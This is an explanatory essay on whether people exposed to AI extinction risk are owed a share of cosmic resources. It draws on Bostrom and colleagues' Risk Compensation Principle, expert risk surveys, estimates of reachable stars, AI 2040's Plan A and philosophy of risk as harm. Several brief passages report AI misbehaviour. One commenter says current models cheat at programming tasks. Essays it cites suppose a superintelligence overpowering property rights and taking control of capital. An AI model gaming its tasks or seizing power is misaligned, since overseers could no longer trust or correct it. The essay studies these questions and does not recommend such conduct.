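# Bearing Extinction Risk as a Ground for Living People's Claims to Cosmic Resources

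## The risk, the resources and the people said to have a claim

People alive while companies and governments build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) run some risk of dying from it, and most never agreed to that risk. Some writers conclude that, if the technology turns out well, these people have a claim to part of the wealth it brings, including matter and energy far beyond Earth. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, wrote that fairness entitles everyone who bears the risk to a "commensurate portion of the benefits if things turn out well", and they based a general Risk Compensation Principle for public policy on this. Such a claim is a *risk-based claim*, meaning that it rests only on a person's having borne the risk.

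### The AI transition

The *AI transition* is the period in which AI surpasses human abilities in all areas and reshapes the economy and the balance of power. Bostrom and colleagues, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, sketch a scenario in which developers produce cheap, generally intelligent machines that can do almost all human work, including scientific research. Early versions help to build better ones. Research speeds up in every other field, and economic growth rises, plausibly by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Within some years, uncrewed spacecraft that can settle other star systems become feasible. They assume that this could happen this century and ask what would follow. The argument about claims is conditional on the same assumption.

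The date of the transition determines who the *living people* are, meaning the humans alive during it. AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asking for the year by which machines have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than humans. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the group's fourth survey, gives the answer as 2061 in 2016 and 2042 in December 2024. For the automation of every occupation, a seemingly similar milestone, the date in the latest survey was 2098, and AI Impacts has no clear explanation for the gap. Most of today's adults will be among the claimants if 2042 is about right, but few will be if 2098 is right, unless medicine has greatly lengthened their lives. In the later case, most of the claimants are not yet born.

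### Extinction risk

*Extinction risk* here means the probability that the AI transition kills all humans. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres 2025) distinguishes Going Extinct, the process in which people die, from Being Extinct, the resulting condition in which no people are left. Many philosophers think Being Extinct would be a far greater loss than the deaths themselves, because it would rule out all later generations. Whether or not they are right, a risk-based claim starts from Going Extinct, because a living person herself stands to lose the rest of her life.

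Extinction is also narrower than *existential catastrophe*, which includes other kinds of permanent ruin, such as a lasting loss of human control over the future. People could survive a catastrophe of that kind. Published estimates often do not distinguish the two, so it helps to check which event each number refers to and by what date.

### What the estimates measure

The broadest recent evidence comes from the AI Impacts survey mentioned above. The group wrote to 19,874 e-mail addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023, received 2,052 replies, and kept 1,580 respondents after removing people it had invited by mistake. Its general question was how likely future AI progress is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%, according to Portfolio.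 Across three wordings of the question, 51% of researchers put the chance at 10% or higher, and 26% at 25% or higher.

The median is often misquoted. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that superintelligence built with current methods would end in disaster, described it in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) as something like a 10% chance "that this technology kills us all". But the question also covered futures in which people survive without power. Some of the 10% belongs to those futures, so the survey's figure for extinction alone must be lower, though the combined question makes it impossible to tell by how much. Only about one in ten of those invited replied, and AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues it used to compile its list. The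 answers were also more than 18 months old when they came out in September 2026.

Two smaller surveys covered different questions. Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers in early October 2026. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, more than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance to an AI-caused catastrophe this century, while nearly half expected AI to be good for humanity overall. The two answers are compatible, and anyone who gives both is describing the situation in which a risk-based claim would arise. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 researchers and experts in the Nordic countries about extinction, or a comparable and permanent loss of control, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports answers of 60 to 80% from three mathematics professors at Chalmers in Gothenburg. Some other respondents called the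 risk low and the evidence very weak, and others thought too little was known to estimate it.

The statements most directly about extinction risk come from individuals. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on AI alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%, according to Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI systems, said the same week that 10% within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate. In an interview described in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he added that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

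Some estimates are higher. In *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, MIRI's president, Nate Soares, told Scripps News that the death of everyone on the planet is the most likely outcome. Torres cites a figure above 95% from Soares's co-author Eliezer Yudkowsky. Torres also cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about 1 in 10 over a hundred years, but that is for existential catastrophe rather than extinction specifically. The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave no number, but Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes him on a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

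Sceptics dispute both the risk estimates and the scenarios behind them. TVW reports that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, considers the danger of an AI takeover overblown and worries more about centralised control of the technology. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that nobody could prove or disprove the predictions. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also has a doctorate in microbiology, doubts one commonly imagined scenario, in which an AI designs a virus. He told Scripps News that building one depends so closely on the order of the steps, the temperature and the environment that the attempt would probably fail.

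None of these figures is a measured frequency, and company employees who speak out in public are not a representative sample of any larger group. The surveys do show that a large part of the field does not regard the risk as negligible, which is nearly enough to support a claim to some compensation. Scaling that compensation to the probability of extinction requires an estimate, and informed people's estimates range from "low" to above 95%. Payment also matters much less at the top of that range, since people who expect to die have more reason to ask that nobody build the technology at all.

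### Cosmic resources

*Cosmic resources* are the matter and energy beyond Earth that a civilisation starting here could eventually reach and use. Bostrom and colleagues put them at 10^18 to 10^20 reachable stars, assuming no other civilisation is in the way. They take the figure from Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), *Eternity in six hours*, a study of what known physics would allow rather than a forecast.

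The method in that study is to send self-replicating machines. A civilisation dismantles Mercury and turns the material into a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. On the study's assumptions this takes about 31 years, because each new batch of collectors powers the next round of mining. The collectors then power the launch of small probes at other galaxies. Each probe carries a replicator, perhaps 30 grams in mass, that can build copies of itself and much else from whatever it finds on arrival. In the most demanding case the study considers for a replicator of that size, launching probes at every reachable galaxy would use about six hours of the Sun's output.

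The number of reachable galaxies depends on the speed of travel. Because the expansion of space is accelerating, nothing that leaves Earth now can ever reach galaxies beyond a certain distance. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes could reach about 116 million galaxies if launched at half the speed of light, and about 4.1 billion if launched at 99% of it. Their totals for the visible universe imply roughly 3 × 10^11 stars per bright galaxy. That gives about 3 × 10^19 reachable stars at the lower speed and 10^21 at the higher, so the range of 10^18 to 10^20 looks cautious compared with the figures in its own source.

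A later estimate, in Ord's *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), is higher. Ord calculates that a signal sent today at the speed of light could reach anything now within 16.5 billion light years, a region with about 20 billion galaxies and between 10^21 and 10^23 stars. This is an upper bound, since no spacecraft travels at light speed. A craft that travels at a constant fraction of light speed reaches that fraction of the distance, and the volume within reach shrinks with the cube of that fraction. At a tenth of light speed, only a thousandth of the matter is within reach, which lowers Ord's range to between 10^18 and 10^20 stars, the same numbers that Bostrom and colleagues use. Much of the thousandfold difference between the two estimates could therefore come from the assumed speed of the spacecraft.

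Both estimates depend on the standard model of cosmology, in which the universe's expansion keeps accelerating. Ord calls this well supported but not settled. He also points out that about 98% of all matter is either dark matter or thin gas between the galaxies, which nobody knows how to use, so a count of stars is only a rough guide to usable resources. Even at light speed, half of the reachable galaxies are more than 30 billion years' travel away. The reachable volume shrinks by only about one part in 5 billion each year, so nobody needs to rush into a risk to keep most of the stars within reach.

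### The share per head

Dividing the stars equally among the about 8.2 billion people now alive would give each person a large number of stars on every estimate. The unit of comparison here is the Milky Way, which has about 2.5 × 10^11 stars by Armstrong and Sandberg's figure.

| Estimate | Reachable stars | Stars per living person | In Milky Ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom and colleagues, low | 10^18 | about 1.2 × 10^8 | 1/2,000 |
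| Bostrom and colleagues, high | 10^20 | about 1.2 × 10^10 | 1/20 |
| Ord, low | 10^21 | about 1.2 × 10^11 | 1/2 |
| Ord, high | 10^23 | about 1.2 × 10^13 | 50 |

On Bostrom and colleagues' figures, an equal division gives each person roughly a hundred million to ten billion stars. The number of claimants hardly affects this. A world population of ten billion would reduce each share by less than a fifth, whereas the uncertainty about the number of stars spans five orders of magnitude. The table shows only what an equal division would yield, not whether anyone has a right to one.

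### How much is claimed, and on what ground

A risk-based claim can be modest or enormous, and writers do not always make clear which they intend.

The weakest version is a claim to *some share*: people who bore the risk should not come away with nothing. A very small allocation would satisfy it. If living people received one millionth of the reachable stars, each would have about 120 stars on the lowest estimate in the table and about 12 million on the highest. Bostrom and colleagues similarly suggest that it may matter little whether a state that has become extremely rich gives away 0.1% or 10% of its income, as long as it does not give 0%.

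A *proportional* claim is a stronger claim, to a share that matches the risk a person bore. Living people's shares would tend to be equal, because extinction kills everyone and so everyone has the same probability of dying from it. But proportionality determines only how one person's share compares with another's, not how much the living should receive in total. Setting that total requires converting a probability of death into a quantity of resources, which depends on what a share is worth to the person who gets it. Bostrom and colleagues' "commensurate portion" seems to be a proportional claim, though they also write more loosely of "a reasonable degree of compensation".

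The strongest version is a claim to a *very large or equal share of everything*, and only this version yields the billions of stars per person in the table. It also requires that nobody else has a competing claim to most cosmic resources, and having borne a risk does not show that. Someone can accept that a villager with no part in AI development deserves something for the danger she was in without accepting that she owns a twentieth of a galaxy.

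Other arguments could also support claims to these resources. A claim from need rests on how badly off a person would be without them. A claim from equality rests on people's equal standing, which gives nobody a better title than anyone else to what no one made. A claim from labour rests on having helped to produce what is claimed, for instance by building the AI systems or the spacecraft. A claim from first possession rests on having reached the resources first and taken them.

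Unlike these claims, a risk-based claim would disappear if the AI transition were perfectly safe, because nobody would have borne any extinction risk. The other claims would remain, since the poor would still be poor, the engineers would still have done their work, and whoever reached a star first would still have reached it first. Bostrom and colleagues offer further reasons for sharing widely that would also remain. One is that nobody yet knows who will profit from advanced AI, so most people would do well to insure one another against ending up with nothing.

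## The argument that those exposed to the risk are owed a share

Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence. If a company or government elsewhere creates a machine superintelligence, she shares the risk, because extinction would kill her along with everyone else. Nobody asked her, and she could not have opted out. They conclude that fairness norms require that she also receive part of the benefits if the technology turns out well. Bostrom had argued similarly in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) that such a project endangers everyone on the planet, including people who do not consent, and that fairness seems to require at least that everyone share in the gains.

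The girl is a useful test case because she has few other claims, having neither worked on AI nor invested in it. But many readers will picture a poor village, and may want her to have something because she is poor. Replacing her with a prosperous retired dentist in Zurich who has also never heard of AI removes that reason. Readers who think the dentist has the same claim as the girl are responding to the risk, while those who hesitate were probably responding, at least partly, to her need.

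### The Risk Compensation Principle

Bostrom and colleagues generalise from the girl's case because, they write, policymakers seem to overlook risks of this kind outside AI too. Their Risk Compensation Principle urges policymakers who aim at the public good to consider arranging compensation for the "probabilistic harm" that some people impose on others, meaning the chance of a loss rather than the loss itself. Bostrom and colleagues think this matters most where nobody could or would pay in full after the harm, for instance because the victim is dead or the person responsible has too little money or insurance.

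Suppose a workshop creates a 1% chance of burning down a neighbour's house, which is worth $200,000. If the workshop's insurer would pay for a new house, paying the neighbour for the risk as well would compensate her twice for the same financial loss. If the workshop would go bankrupt instead, she faces an uncovered expected loss of $2,000 (1% of $200,000), and paying her that amount in advance would make up for it on average. Extinction is a more extreme version of the bankruptcy, since nobody would be left to pay or be paid. People can be compensated only before the outcome is known, or afterwards if the harm has not happened. Bostrom and colleagues have the later payment in mind, because they want people to receive part of the benefits.

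The principle is weaker than its name suggests, because it requires only that policymakers *consider* compensation and leaves open who should pay. It also cannot independently support the girl's claim, because it is a generalisation from her case. Someone who doubts that she has a claim will also doubt the principle.

In a footnote, the authors warn that policymakers could apply the principle in a way that discourages useful risk-taking, including many experiments and innovations. Charging people for the harms they cause while ignoring the benefits they create can be worse than doing neither. Suppose a research team can run an experiment that costs it $10 million and earns it $12 million. Outsiders would gain $50 million from the results and bear a risk worth $5 million. If the law does neither, the team runs the experiment and makes $2 million, and the world as a whole gains $47 million.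 If the law charges the team for the outsiders' risk but gives it no credit for their gains, the team would lose $3 million, so it cancels the experiment and the world loses out on the $47 million.

AI developers could say they are in the same position, since most of the benefits of their work might go to other people. But the result depends on the numbers. If the outsiders' risk were worth $60 million instead of $5 million, the experiment would cost the world a net $8 million, but the team would still want to run it, and the charge would rightly stop them. The footnote is a warning about how to apply the principle, not a reason to exempt developers from it. Separately, a promise of compensation might make people more willing to take dangerous risks.

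### The argument in five premises

Neither the girl's case nor the general principle mentions stars. An argument that runs from exposure to a claim on cosmic resources needs five premises:

1. The AI transition exposes living people to extinction risk, and most of them have not consented to it.
2. People who bear such a risk without consenting have a claim to compensation, even if the harm never happens.
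3. Someone owes that compensation and will be able to pay it after the transition.
4. Cosmic resources are a proper means of payment.
5. The amount due is large, even in comparison with everything a civilisation could reach.

If all five are true, living people have a claim to a large part of the reachable universe. If only the first four are true, they have a claim to something, which might be very little.

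Bostrom and colleagues write that all humans would bear the risk, "whether or not they participate in or consent to the project". That wording covers more people than their principle, which concerns risk from *another's* activities. The head of an AI company is at risk partly from her own activities, so the principle, strictly applied, would give her less than someone uninvolved in AI, or nothing. Yet the authors want everyone alive at the transition to receive a share, and they do not explain why developers should be included. The best reason may be that sorting eight billion people by their involvement in AI would be very difficult, while giving shares to a few thousand developers who have no such claim would barely reduce everyone else's.

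**Compensation for exposure.** Many people would say that someone who comes through a danger unharmed has lost nothing, so the claim that exposure alone calls for compensation needs a defence. Bostrom and colleagues offer only an appeal to fairness, and they say an actor should accept the conclusion to the extent that fairness is already among that actor's standards. They make it conditional because they try to stay neutral between moral and political views, and ask in which direction the special circumstances of superintelligence should shift the views people already hold. The appeal therefore gives no reason to change to someone who puts no weight on fairness.

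The method also affects the kind of conclusion they can reach. They call sharing the benefits a *desideratum*, a desirable feature of policy that policymakers weigh against others, such as safety and speedy progress. Debts do not usually work like that. A borrower cannot refuse to repay a loan because she has found a better use for the money. So saying that someone *owes* the girl a share goes further than saying that it would be desirable for her to have one, though their statement that fairness norms "require" a share is closer to the stronger claim.

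If people exposed to the risk are owed a share, someone must owe it, but the authors don't say who. Policymakers are supposed to arrange the transfer, though the resources could come from the developers who created the risk, the governments that permitted it or the people who later profit from it. Each would need a separate justification.

The text refers to "benefits" in general, and its estimate of reachable stars appears in a footnote to a separate discussion of how rich the world might become. Still, there are reasons to compensate people with a share of the stars. Nobody owns the stars now, so giving them away takes no one's property, and they would come within reach because the dangerous project had succeeded.

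The difficulty is that compensation has to be worth something to the person who receives it, and the nearest large galaxy is more than two million years away even at the speed of light. Bostrom and colleagues think that advanced technology might remove the limits ageing places on human lifespans, and that people who expect this could be willing to wait. Anyone else would want to exchange her share of distant stars for something close enough to use in her lifetime.

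### How large a portion the authors claim

The original argument does not include the premise about size. In their formal statement of the desideratum, which they call *universal benefit*, Bostrom and colleagues ask only that everybody get "some share of the benefit". Neither this nor their references to a "commensurate" portion and "reasonable" compensation implies that people are owed a large part of the universe.

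Their most concrete example of generosity is much smaller. They imagine an economy so productive that 5% of its output would provide everyone with $40,000 a year, along with futuristic healthcare and other goods. At the 2018 population of 7.6 billion, this would require world output of about $6 quadrillion, 50 to 75 times its 2017 level, depending on how one converts currencies. They defend this income on a different ground, *epsilon-magnanimity*, which is their term for the special importance of a very rich society giving more than nothing. But the same payment might also satisfy universal benefit, because they set no higher minimum.

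Another item on their list, *continuity*, even counts against a very large equal share. They ask that the transition not reshuffle wealth more than necessary, which partly means not making future wealth less correlated with present wealth than it has to be. Dividing nearly everything equally among the living would make present wealth almost irrelevant, while a modest payment to everyone would not.

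*(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, a reader's summary posted online, already broadens the claim by reducing the argument to the idea that existential risks involve everyone, "so everyone should get proportional benefit". Readers can easily go from proportional shares to equal ones, and then from equal shares of some fund to equal shares of everything. Nothing in the original argument supports the last step, so anyone who defends it has to argue for it separately, for instance by working out how much people would demand before accepting a serious chance of death.

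### AI 2040's division of space

A proposal to give every living person a share of space does not have to be based on extinction risk. The main recent example is in *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by AI Futures Project, the group behind the earlier forecast *AI 2027*. The group calls it Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. The *ai 2040 plan a thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum credits it to Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo. In the scenario, the United States and China act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and humanity then prepares to settle other stars.

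In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who did some of the writing for the plan, says the team moved the division of space out of the main text because they worried that policymakers in Washington would find auctions of galaxies too strange. It now appears in an epilogue and a supplement on space governance. Under these proposals, people receive claims to resources in space, which they can sell for assets on Earth. If Ord's 20 billion reachable galaxies were divided equally, each person would have two or three. The epilogue also includes a plan to reserve 10% of resources for people who behaved altruistically, and the supplement discusses releasing space in stages, with a tenth now, a tenth in a century and a tenth in a millennium.

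One reason in the supplement for settling the division early is that people who expect bargaining power to decide who gets what will spend the most dangerous years competing for position instead of cooperating to reduce the risk. Alexander adds his own reason, that powerful AI would create a surplus large enough to satisfy everyone. Neither reason depends on what anyone has suffered or risked. The first treats shares as a way to secure cooperation, and the second is about how little people would have to give up to be generous. The reserve for altruists has another basis, since it rewards good conduct.

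These grounds would treat the girl in Azerbaijan differently. If the aim is to stop people from competing for position, shares must go first to those who could disrupt an agreement, such as powerful governments and companies. She could not, so she would get a share only if including everyone were the easiest arrangement to agree on. A risk-based claim would entitle her to a share even if leaving her out caused no trouble.

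### The objection to tradable shares

Critics of the epilogue object that free trade in these claims would undo their wide distribution. People who were already rich when superintelligence arrived would buy up other people's galaxies, making the inequality of that moment permanent. Something similar happened in Russia after the Soviet Union collapsed. Russians received vouchers for shares in state companies, many sold them cheaply, and within a decade a small group had gained control. The consequences in space could be more serious than unequal luxury, because if people could eventually live as long as their energy lasted, the owner of a thousand galaxies could live about a thousand times as long as the owner of one.

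Prices might be low for what people were selling. Average wealth worldwide is roughly $60,000 per person, or about $490 trillion in total. If all reachable galaxies together sold for that much, each would cost about $25,000, and someone with a trillion dollars could buy 40 million of them. But this assumes that most people want to sell. If they held out for higher prices, buyers might be able to afford only a small minority of the claims.

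People in Plan A would also need cash less than Russians did in the 1990s. According to Astral Codex Ten, a "citizen's dividend" rises from $25,000 per person a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. That dividend seems to be for citizens of the leading countries. Other countries get a share of AI-generated wealth in return for following the rules, but it is unclear how much would reach a village in Azerbaijan.

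One remedy would be to forbid the sale of shares, as many countries forbid the sale of organs. Another would be to leave most of space unallocated, so that later allocations could correct earlier mistakes. The supplement itself mentions a possible waiting period before people may sell, but describes even this as somewhat paternalistic.

The objection is much weaker when the share is compensation. People are normally free to spend compensation as they like, and a person who sells her stars at a fair price has still received what she was due. A ban on sales would make the share worth less to anyone who cannot wait millions of years for it. The complaint about concentrated ownership comes from a concern for equality, which people who accept risk-based claims may or may not share. A risk-based claim does require a fair price, however. A holder who does not understand what she owns, and who sells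 to a buyer with far better AI advice, may end up with much less than she was owed.

### Open Global Investment

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes another way to spread the gains. One or more corporations would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, under rules set by a government. The model includes stronger corporate governance than usual, wide international shareholding and protection against expropriation. Further international agreements could be added where desirable and feasible.

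Shareholders in this model have a claim because they invested, and they would have the same claim even if AI carried no risk. The size of each claim also depends on the investment, so someone with 10,000 times as many shares as her neighbour gets 10,000 times the gains, although both faced the same risk of dying. The girl in Azerbaijan has no savings and has never heard of the companies, so she gets nothing unless someone buys shares for her or a government taxes the profits and sends her some of the revenue.

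Bostrom's model allows such additions, and wide shareholding could make them easier, for example if many governments held shares for their citizens. But the model's protection against expropriation limits them. Investors could plan for a moderate tax that governments announced in advance, whereas a later transfer of most of the gains to everyone who had borne the risk would look to them much like the expropriation the model is meant to prevent.

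### Whether any claim would survive the transition

Share certificates, treaties and promises of compensation are worthless if nobody honours them after the transition. *on owning galaxies*, an online essay, argues that property rights would not last, because they depend on the power to enforce them and a superintelligent AI would have far more power than any state or owner. The Aztecs were rich, but the Spanish had the stronger army and took their gold. Even an AI that nominally respected contracts could probably persuade people to sign their property away. *dos capital*, another essay, raises the same doubt about owning galaxies, and adds that if AIs are allowed to own capital, they will end up controlling all of it.

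Much of this concerns futures in which humans have lost control of AI. A risk-based claim applies only if things turn out well, so its failure in those futures is no objection to it. *on owning galaxies* makes the more relevant point that even an AI with humanity's interests at heart would have no reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth existed when it took over. That should worry a shareholder more than the girl, because her claim does not depend on what she already owns. A benevolent AI that disregarded who owned which shares might still care about what people had been put through without their consent.

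A reply below the essay, evidently by Alexander, describes the survival of property as one possibility among many. AI companies train their models to follow a written specification, which includes serving users and not breaking the law. If that method kept working, today's institutions could evolve gradually and money could keep its value, partly because the people in charge would be rich and want to preserve the social order. Another commenter answers that current models cheat at programming tasks, which suggests that they have not really absorbed their specifications.

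If Alexander's scenario is right, existing wealth would carry over by default, but a risk-based claim would not, because no law recognises it today. Someone would have to write it into law or a treaty while those who bear the risk still had some influence. But Alexander does not expect a few owners to take everything. In Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, he calls that outcome a "tiny shoreline" between total annihilation and unlimited plenty.

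Distance is also a problem for anyone who receives a galaxy. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) points out that if an aggressor seized one, its neighbours might not find out for millions of years, and might then prefer to stay out of the conflict. The *AI 2040* supplement suggests that every probe sent to another star should carry a "nightwatchman", a superintelligent AI that stops colonists from seizing others' resources. In Forethought's version, the nightwatchman stays more powerful than anything else in the colony, monitors its industry and computing, and lets no new probe leave without a copy of itself.

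A flaw shared by all the copies could endanger every settlement at once, and a badly chosen rule could last forever. Forethought would probably oppose the scheme unless there were strong guarantees that the nightwatchmen would enforce only a narrow set of rules. Giving the girl a share of distant galaxies therefore requires surveillance across the whole settled universe, while giving her income, healthcare or resources near Earth requires only institutions that can reach her.

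## Whether a risk that never turns into harm calls for compensation

Anyone who lives to collect a share of cosmic resources will have escaped the death it is meant to compensate for, so her claim has to rest only on her exposure to the risk. Philosophers test such claims with cases like this one. While a woman is asleep, her housemate comes in with a revolver that has one bullet in its six chambers, spins the cylinder, aims at her and pulls the trigger. The gun doesn't fire. The housemate never does it again, and the woman wakes unhurt and never learns what happened.

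Almost everyone agrees that the housemate acted wrongly. It is less clear that she owes the sleeper anything, because the sleeper was not injured or frightened and lost no wages. In *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, Rowe calls this kind of risk *pure* because the threatened harm does not happen and the person exposed has no beliefs about the risk. Many people think a victim of wrongdoing should get compensation only if the wrong also harmed her. Rowe points out that if exposure is itself a harm, many more acts require compensation. The girl in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would be in the sleeper's position if the transition went well.

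### Whether exposure is itself a harm

Finkelstein (2003), in *Is Risk a Harm?*, argued that risk is itself a harm, because people have a legitimate interest in avoiding unwanted risks, and someone who imposes such a risk damages that interest even if no injury follows. She relies partly on the claims that people would, other things being equal, rather not face a chance of injury, and that thwarting a preference makes a person worse off. If she is right, the sleeper has been harmed and has an ordinary claim to compensation.

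One objection is that the sleeper presumably wants to avoid the risk only because she wants to avoid being shot. Someone who wants snow in the mountains only so that he can ski gains nothing from a snowfall if he stays at home. Similarly, the sleeper seems to lose nothing when the housemate puts her at risk, because she wanted to avoid the risk only to stay alive, and she did. Zhou defends the preference account in *Undesirably risky affairs* but concedes that it is widely unpopular. Some people may dislike being at risk in itself, and the account could count them as harmed. But a claim that depended on this unusual preference would not cover everyone alive.

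Another objection concerns people whom the risk kills. Suppose one gunman loads half the chambers of his revolver, another loads a quarter, and each kills his victim. If risk were an extra harm, the first victim would have suffered more than the second, which is hard to believe. Finkelstein replies that when the threatened harm occurs, it absorbs the harm of the risk. But if death counts as a loss of 100 and each risk as a proportional loss, the risks alone are losses of 50 and 25. Death would then add 50 to the first victim's loss and 75 to the second's, and it is hard to explain why the amounts should differ.

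The legal philosopher Stephen Perry denies that risk is a harm. Handfield and Pisciotta's *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?* sets out his argument. Perry first asks what kind of probability could be harmful. *Epistemic* probability is how strongly the evidence supports a prediction. Perry thinks it cannot harm anyone, because if the evidence suggested a 25% chance of injury when the true chance was zero, people would say afterwards that there had been no risk.

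*Objective* probability is a feature of the world, such as how often acts of a certain type cause injury, and it depends on how one classifies the act. The housemate's shot belongs to the class of shots from a revolver with one bullet in six chambers, and a sixth of those shots kill. If the laws of nature fix every outcome in advance, it also belongs to a narrower class, shots with the cylinder in exactly that position, none of which kill. Perry thinks that nothing in the world determines which class is right, and that people use the narrowest one they have figures for. Whether the housemate harmed the sleeper would then depend on how much people knew about revolvers.

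Rowe reaches the same conclusion with other cases. In one, the shooter has loaded a blank by mistake, so the danger exists only in her mind and cannot set back anyone's interests. In another, a lottery machine will fire a gun if it draws ball 13 out of 20, and a perfect predictor knows that it will draw a different ball. If a guardian of the potential victim's interests knew this too, they would not pay anything to have the machine switched off. Rowe concludes that the shooters act wrongly but that the risk itself does no harm.

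This dispute matters more for AI than for the sleeper, whose odds anyone could work out by counting the gun's chambers. If the AI transition goes well, survivors may never know whether they were lucky or the systems had been safe all along. As Rowe reads her, Finkelstein counts only objective risk as harm. Developers could therefore reply that the good outcome is itself some evidence that the objective risk was small. That reply would not work if the claim rested on the evidence available when they took the risk. Handfield and Pisciotta prefer that standard for judging wrongs, and use the probability that a reasonable person would have calculated at the time.

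### Lost options, insult and fear

On another account, the victim loses some freedom. John Oberdiek argues in *Imposing Risk* (2017) that a risk leaves a person fewer safe options from which to plan her life. If someone sets a trap on a path, a walker can no longer take that path safely, even if she never goes near it and never hears of the trap. She has lost some autonomy, though she has suffered no material injury.

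Oberdiek's account of how risk reduces autonomy fits a person walking among traps better than a sleeping victim of Russian roulette, who was not choosing anything when the gun clicked and had all her usual choices the next morning. It also doesn't easily explain why nobody may play Russian roulette with a baby, who has no plans to disrupt. A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, finds the account inadequate. Although extinction risk could look like the extreme case, with a trap on every path, a danger that is the same on every path gives a person no reason to avoid any of them, and if the trap never springs, she can carry out whatever plan she likes.

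Placani (2017) argues in *When the Risk of Harm Harms* that intentionally imposing a risk on someone without her consent can set back her interest in dignity. This explains much of what is disturbing about the housemate, who treats another person's life as a plaything. Rowe objects that a shooter who has unknowingly loaded a blank treats her victim with equal contempt, so the insult does not depend on any real chance of death. If so, compensating the victim for the insult would not be compensating her for the risk.

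Placani's argument also applies less clearly to AI developers, who usually do not want anyone to be in danger. McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, discusses two cases that differ in this way. In one, a man's Sunday drive exposes Jones, who lives by the road, to a one-in-a-million chance of death. In the other, the man gets the same pleasure from firing at Jones with a gun that has one bullet in a million chambers. Many people would allow the drive and forbid the shooting, although the danger and the pleasure are equal. Developers resemble the driver in what they intend, though many researchers think AI development is vastly riskier than the drive.

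Fear is a more familiar kind of harm. In chapter 4 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asks why a society should forbid people to violate one another's rights if they always compensate their victims afterwards. Part of his answer is that if anyone could break a stranger's arm for a fee, everyone would live in dread, including people who were never attacked. Attackers would compensate only their victims, so the others would receive nothing for their fear. Nozick therefore thinks a society has reason to prohibit such acts rather than merely require compensation for them.

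Nozick then considers acts that only risk violating someone's rights. A society could forbid them, permit them if the actor pays those he actually injures, or permit them if he pays everyone he endangers. Nozick finds the last option plausible if imposing the risk already violates a right, perhaps because people know of the danger and fear it. He notes that workers in dangerous jobs already receive higher wages whether or not they are hurt.

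The sleeper felt no fear, so Nozick's argument gives her no claim. It could give one to people who have spent years worrying about AI, but an anxious newspaper reader would then be due more than the girl in Azerbaijan. If someone frightened the girl by telling her about the danger, the two would be due the same. *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm* (Maheshwari 2021) distinguishes the view that risk is in itself a loss of well-being from the view that it merely has harmful consequences. Fear is one of those consequences, and it can support only the claims of people who were afraid.

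### A right not to be put at risk

The sleeper may have a claim even if the housemate did not harm her. Bowen observes that people in such cases would feel wronged if they found out what had happened, which suggests that someone violated their rights. On one proposal, people have a right not to come too close to harm, as well as a right not to suffer it. The sleeper could easily have died, so the housemate violated the first right and avoided violating the second only by luck.

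Almost everything people do puts somebody at risk. Nozick thought this a serious problem for theories of natural rights, since a right against every risk would forbid driving, and a right against only large risks would need a dividing line. McCarthy answers that people have a right against all risks of harm, but that others may infringe it for a good enough reason. He compares it to a property right. If someone suddenly needs a little of her absent neighbour's medicine to survive, she may take it, but she must compensate the neighbour afterwards. The neighbour's property right explains why she owes compensation, even though it did not forbid her from taking the medicine.

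On this view, the greater the burden on the people at risk, the more good an action must do to be permissible. McCarthy measures that burden by the expected loss, so a 10% chance of losing ten units is as bad as the certain loss of one. Ordinary driving easily meets this standard, speeding usually does not, and exposing someone to high levels of radiation without her consent is normally impermissible however much good it does.

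McCarthy counts even tiny risks as infringing rights because they can affect many people. Suppose a man can dump a dangerous chemical in a pond, giving one neighbour a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, or in a river, giving a million people a one-in-a-million chance each. If only risks as large as the neighbour's infringe rights, dumping the chemical in the river infringes no one's rights, although it kills one person on average. A one-in-a-million risk of extinction would amount to about 8,200 expected deaths among the world's 8.2 billion people.

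McCarthy's theory supports the survivors' claim even if building advanced AI is the right decision. Developers might persuade everyone that the expected benefits justify the danger and still owe compensation, like the woman who took the medicine.

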